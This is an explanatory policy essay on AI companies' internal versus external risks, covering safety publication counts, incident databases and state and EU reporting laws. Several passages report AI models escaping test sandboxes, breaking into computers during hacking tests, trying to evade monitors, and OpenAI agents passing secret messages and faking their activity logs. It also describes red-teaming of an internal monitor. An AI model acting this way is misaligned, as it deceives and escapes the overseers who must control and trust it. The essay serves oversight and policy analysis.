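Among papers on generative AI, 4 per cent of those from companies and 6 per cent of those from universities dealt with a high-risk area. Most of the papers were not about safety. Safety and reliability made up only 16 per cent of company papers, so the neglected subjects are a larger share of safety research than the 4 per cent suggests. The search would also miss any relevant paper whose title and abstract contained none of the chosen words, which could include studies of emotional reliance such as the one OpenAI ran with MIT.

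Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry most about existential risk. They argue that this group sees the model itself as the source of danger and gives less attention to how businesses use it. If this is right, some company researchers favour distant risks over visible ones because they believe the distant ones are worse, which is the opposite of visibility bias.

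However, the finding doesn't show that companies put internal risks first, because research done before release can also address external risks. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for weapons, for example, happens before release but addresses an external risk.

Many of the neglected harms are also hard to see. Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. These problems develop mostly in private conversations, so their neglect is compatible with visibility bias. Copyright is a better counterexample, because nearly 30 lawsuits had made the problem obvious by early 2025, yet the companies had published only about two papers on it.

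### What papers reveal about total effort

A company can put a lot of work into a problem without writing papers about it. The small number of papers on copyright doesn't prove that the companies ignored it, since OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to the Raine family's lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection. But filters are among the main safeguards on public chatbots, and Anthropic's staff spent weeks rewriting and retraining one of them.

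Companies also have reasons not to publish what they learn about harm from their products. Strauss and colleagues point out that a company's detailed records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, exposing it to lawsuits. They add that companies increasingly keep research findings internal. This is a version of the disclosure explanation, but here outsiders would undercount work on external risks.

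Together with the White House scores, this suggests that published work is a poor sample of both kinds of effort. Companies publish little about weight security because it could help thieves, and little about harm to users because it could help people who sue them. Alignment research carries less of either risk and attracts recruits, so it may make up a larger share of companies' published work than of their total work.

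Counts of papers also depend heavily on which topics are included. The Future of Life Institute counts only technical research relevant to extreme risks, and leaves out subjects such as factual errors. It found 127 publications from 2023 to May 2026: 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta and four from Alibaba. The yearly total rose from 22 in 2023 to 40 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, and there were 24 more in the first five months of 2026. So companies kept publishing this kind of research as competition grew. But these totals can't be divided between external and internal risk, because a single paper on detecting deception could help both to protect customers and to monitor internal agents.

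### Staff and spending

The best test would compare how many people and how much money a company devotes to each risk. No leading AI company appears to have published these figures. The 2026 survey included a question about the number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, but only Z.ai gave a figure. It reported more than ten people working on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and jailbreak prevention. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas without giving staff numbers.

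Even a list of team sizes would leave some effort uncounted. An engineer who limits access to the model weights may belong to the general security department, and a researcher may split the week between monitoring internal agents and working on a product. The list would also omit computing power, and monitoring can use a lot of it.

Companies are more open about money they give to others. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research, and the index lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5–15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion within a year, partly on making society more resilient to AI. These grants may do a lot of good, but they are public by design and don't show what the companies spend on their own security.

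The most specific staffing figures for internal risk are still those for Anthropic's staff transfers in April and November. These figures measure changes in effort, and Anthropic hasn't said how many people were already working on security or product safety.

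## Public incident databases and laws on internal use

Counting accidents is another way to judge how companies handle each kind of risk, and it depends less on what they publish about their safety work. Two public databases collect harmful events involving AI, and California requires companies to report the most serious ones to the state. But these records rarely include accidents inside a company unless somebody gets hurt or the company chooses to reveal them.

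### How events get into the databases

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incidents monitor. Software scans the news, groups articles about the same event, and labels the event an incident if it caused harm or a hazard if it could have but didn't. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, relies more on people. Anyone can submit an event with a link to a public report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to add it.

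Before an event can enter either database, someone has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system and make it public. A chatbot's insult that spreads on social media gets in easily, but an employee's theft of model weights gets in only if the company, a court or a whistleblower reveals it. Many external harms, such as bad advice in a private chat, never get in. A breakdown of the databases' entries by type of harm will therefore understate harms that are hard to see.

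Suppose products and internal systems each cause 1,000 equally serious harms in a year, and the press covers 5 per cent of the product harms and 0.5 per cent of the internal ones. The databases will contain 50 product incidents and five internal ones. A company that divided its effort in proportion to these counts would put about 91 per cent into products, when half would be right. Correcting the counts would require knowing what share of internal harms the press covers, which is hard to estimate because outsiders don't know about the unreported ones.

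### An example from the OECD's monitor

The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers the break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests. It is dated 1 September 2026, more than four months after the first break-in, in April. Most of that delay came from Anthropic, which did not disclose the break-ins until 30 July. The entry also mentions a pause in training and organisational changes, so news of Anthropic's 31 August account probably prompted it. The OECD may have covered the July announcement separately.

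The entry shows that such records can be incomplete and inaccurate. It leaves out the January break-in that Anthropic found in August. Its AI-generated summary gives misconfigured test environments as the cause, much as Anthropic did before it revised its explanation in September. An automatic label lists the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", although Claude was trying to break into computers.

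A more serious problem is that the entry exists only because Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found. A company that looks hard for accidents and admits them will therefore have a worse record in these databases than one that never looks. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers could have had such accidents without disclosing them, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

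### Tens of thousands of incidents under review

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had escaped from isolated test environments, hijacked websites, set up message boards and tried to get around monitors. Many of these incidents were not public, and Mills's sources expected the total to grow.

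This number is hard to compare with the count in a public database because it includes failed attempts, and most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some came from tests similar to red-teaming. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping.

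Companies also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even low rates of misbehaviour produce large totals. If a model misbehaved in 5 per cent of 400,000 runs, the company would have 20,000 incidents to review. A company that tests more will find more incidents, so a high count can reflect extensive testing as well as a dangerous model.

The definition of an incident matters just as much. The 80 or so cases of lost control in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are a tiny fraction of the total Mills reported, probably because losing control of an agent is a much narrower category than problematic behaviour. Outsiders can't say what share of serious incidents the companies have disclosed until someone defines "serious" and applies the definition to every company's records.

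The review is also some evidence for the disclosure explanation, since the companies were examining far more internal misbehaviour than the public knew about. But this was after the attack on Hugging Face, when they were under intense scrutiny.

### What SB 53 requires companies to say about internal risks

A law can require companies to disclose things that journalists would not find. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties on internal use apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

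Each of these large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover ten topics, and three of them bear directly on internal risk:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and protections before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally"
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company
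- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

California's legislators therefore considered hidden risks, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of these protections. A company with weak security could comply by describing it honestly and doing what it described. Companies may also redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they explain the redactions where they can and keep the full version for five years.

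A separate duty to publish a report on each new model applies only when a company "deploys" the model, meaning makes it available to a third party. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count, so Anthropic's contractor platforms and the hacking tests run by its outside partner would both fall outside the definition. Release triggers the requirement, much as it triggered the older safety tests that METR criticised.

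SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must limit access to staff who need to see them. The summaries can make internal risks more visible to a few officials, but not to customers, journalists or researchers.

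### A theft that hurts nobody goes unreported

Under SB 53, developers must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Event | Harm required before it counts |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, changes or copies model weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
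| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from an event on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, and tests designed to provoke it don't count |

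If a foreign spy agency copied a company's best model, the company would have no duty under this definition to report the theft until somebody was hurt. By then it might be impossible to connect the injury to the theft. Even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, their loss alone probably wouldn't trigger the duty, because a catastrophic risk must involve the model itself doing something, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage either.

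Deaths and injuries are among the harms that outsiders are most likely to notice without a report. Only SB 53's provision on deception clearly covers a danger that has not hurt anyone, so the law does the least to reveal internal failures when outsiders have no other way to learn of them.

If companies had to report every escape from a test environment, the state might receive tens of thousands of reports and miss the few that mattered. A higher threshold is meant to prevent this, but it could depend on what a thief or a model had gained access to instead of requiring an injury. Thefts of a leading company's weights should be rare enough for the state to examine each one.

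### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the July attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured.

It is less clear whether the part on deception applied. OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. KQED writes that it expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that test measured hacking ability. OpenAI could still have argued that the deception didn't materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

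KQED also notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but that no comparable rule required AI companies to tell the public about their models' escapes. OpenAI's executives made a similar distinction in 2023, when they kept a break-in quiet partly because the hacker had taken no customer information. Both practices give more weight to harms with identifiable victims than to the loss of a dangerous technology.

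Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. Wiener has an interest in defending it, but an auditor might at least have asked how OpenAI isolated its tests.

### Rules in New York, Illinois and the European Union

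An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required reports of theft, unauthorised access or escape of model weights. The incident had to give clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be injured. That version also listed a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested as a safety incident, which could have covered the Hugging Face attack.

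*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and negotiated an amendment with legislators. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the act's earlier definition of a reportable incident with California's, so New York also requires an injury. But companies must report incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and they need the state's approval to depart from quarterly reporting on internal use.

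Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days and give the state the full report on request. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that developers must send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use.

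A European Union code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The comparison below uses Kwon and Casper's description of the code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 |
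| Reports on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No fixed schedule, but a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Is a theft of weights reportable if it injures nobody? | No | No | Probably not, since its definitions closely follow California's | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
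| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes | No, relies mainly on companies' own reports |

The EU code is therefore stronger on thefts than the American laws are, but weaker on models that a company never releases. For unreleased models, regulators mostly get a general description of the company's safety process, because companies must submit the detailed reports only when they put a model on the market.

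Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps. California and Illinois both require large developers to let employees raise concerns anonymously and to update them monthly on the investigation. Illinois also requires developers to give officers and directors a quarterly summary of these concerns, which could matter a lot if hidden risks get too little attention from senior managers. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

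### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper examined these rules in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, and found three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight.

The scope of the rules is unclear. Rules in California and New York refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so each company has to decide when an experiment has become a tool its staff rely on. In the EU, the AI Act exempts systems built only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover a model that speeds up commercial development, but nobody has tested the boundary. They suggest applying the rules to systems that do certain things, such as work the company relies on, or that have used a certain amount of computing power. A computing threshold would be easier to verify but might cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

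The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. Public products are released in versions, but a company can change an internal system every day. Suppose a company's staff improve a model by 1 per cent each working day, and the company reassesses it only after a single change of 10 per cent or more. No single change would trigger a reassessment, but after 60 working days the model would be about 82 per cent better. A quarterly report would show some of this improvement, but by then the company would already have been using a much stronger model.

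Finally, regulators know too little to check what companies tell them. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying test results. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials demand a model's code, training data and weights, but they would first need to know the model existed. New York partly solves this by making large developers register, though registration doesn't reveal which models they use internally. By contrast, nuclear plants have on-site government inspectors with access to live monitoring data.

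Illinois's audits could narrow this last gap by giving an outsider a reason to look beyond the summaries, but that depends on how much the auditors see. For example, an audit limited to the safeguards a company lists would miss a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### What companies could disclose about internal deployment

The laws leave companies to decide what their reports on internal use contain. In April 2026, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed a list of questions about models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four:

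- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report at least every 90 days, and sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. They prefer a separate report to a section in each release's accompanying document, because much internal work never leads to a particular product. The public would get a general version, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

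These questions would have revealed some of the problems of 2026 but not others. The fourth might have exposed how little anyone was checking training environments at Anthropic before its April freeze. But the proposal covers models that do sensitive work for the company, such as research or coding. Taking a test doesn't obviously count as such work, so a company could have answered all four questions well while its test environments were leaking. None of the four questions covers the protection of weights either.

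### Objections about secrecy and burden

A detailed description of an internal monitor would be useful to a thief, and a misaligned model might read it too. Competitors could infer from information about computing power that a company has started training a new model, and might speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks by publishing only general information, delaying some of it, and sending sensitive details through the secure channels auditors already use. Kwon and Casper add that banks, nuclear operators and drug companies already give regulators confidential information.

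Private sharing can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. He wouldn't have found them from a public report, or if Anthropic had kept the system completely secret.

The burden on companies is harder to judge. Charnock and colleagues expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models, but they did not estimate its size. They also suggest that reports could be short when little has changed. Kwon and Casper warn that a broad definition of internal deployment could burden ordinary research, while a narrow one would be easy to evade. Paperwork also takes security engineers' time away from security, which matters more at a company with a small team.

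Charnock and colleagues also object that a company required to publish whatever it finds may look less carefully, a concern especially relevant to visibility bias. Confidential reviews reduce this risk because bad findings cause less embarrassment. Another risk is that companies will cite competitors' worse practices as a reason not to improve their own.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record can later count against them. That seems too optimistic for hidden risks, since a false statement can hurt a company only if someone discovers that it's false. SB 53 does prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith.

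### Have the laws changed what companies do?

There is little evidence so far that the laws have changed how companies treat internal risks. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its reports on internal use are secret. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

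In an early dispute over SB 53, reported in Fortune, a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Even without a ruling, the dispute suggests that the law might work partly by letting outsiders challenge a company that doesn't follow its published framework. But the group noticed this alleged violation because OpenAI had released a product, and a broken promise about internal use would be much harder to spot.

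SB 53 may have influenced how Anthropic handled Mythos Preview. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before employees could use it widely. That fits the law's requirement for a review before extensive internal use, but Anthropic also had its own good reasons to be careful with a model that was so good at hacking.

The companies disclosed their models' break-ins even though California didn't require it. Afterwards, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Either publicity or new information could explain the request, as with OpenAI's other changes after the attack. A company that already plans to disclose such incidents may also want its competitors to face the same duty.

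*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends SB 53 as a first step that lets companies design their own protections while giving the government ways to check their claims. It also urges California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic.

Starting in January 2027, California must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents. The report will combine and anonymise the cases, so the public won't learn which company had an accident. Few internal failures meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so readers couldn't conclude from a short report that few failures had occurred. Publishing scores changed where nursing homes put their effort, but the public could see how each home had performed.
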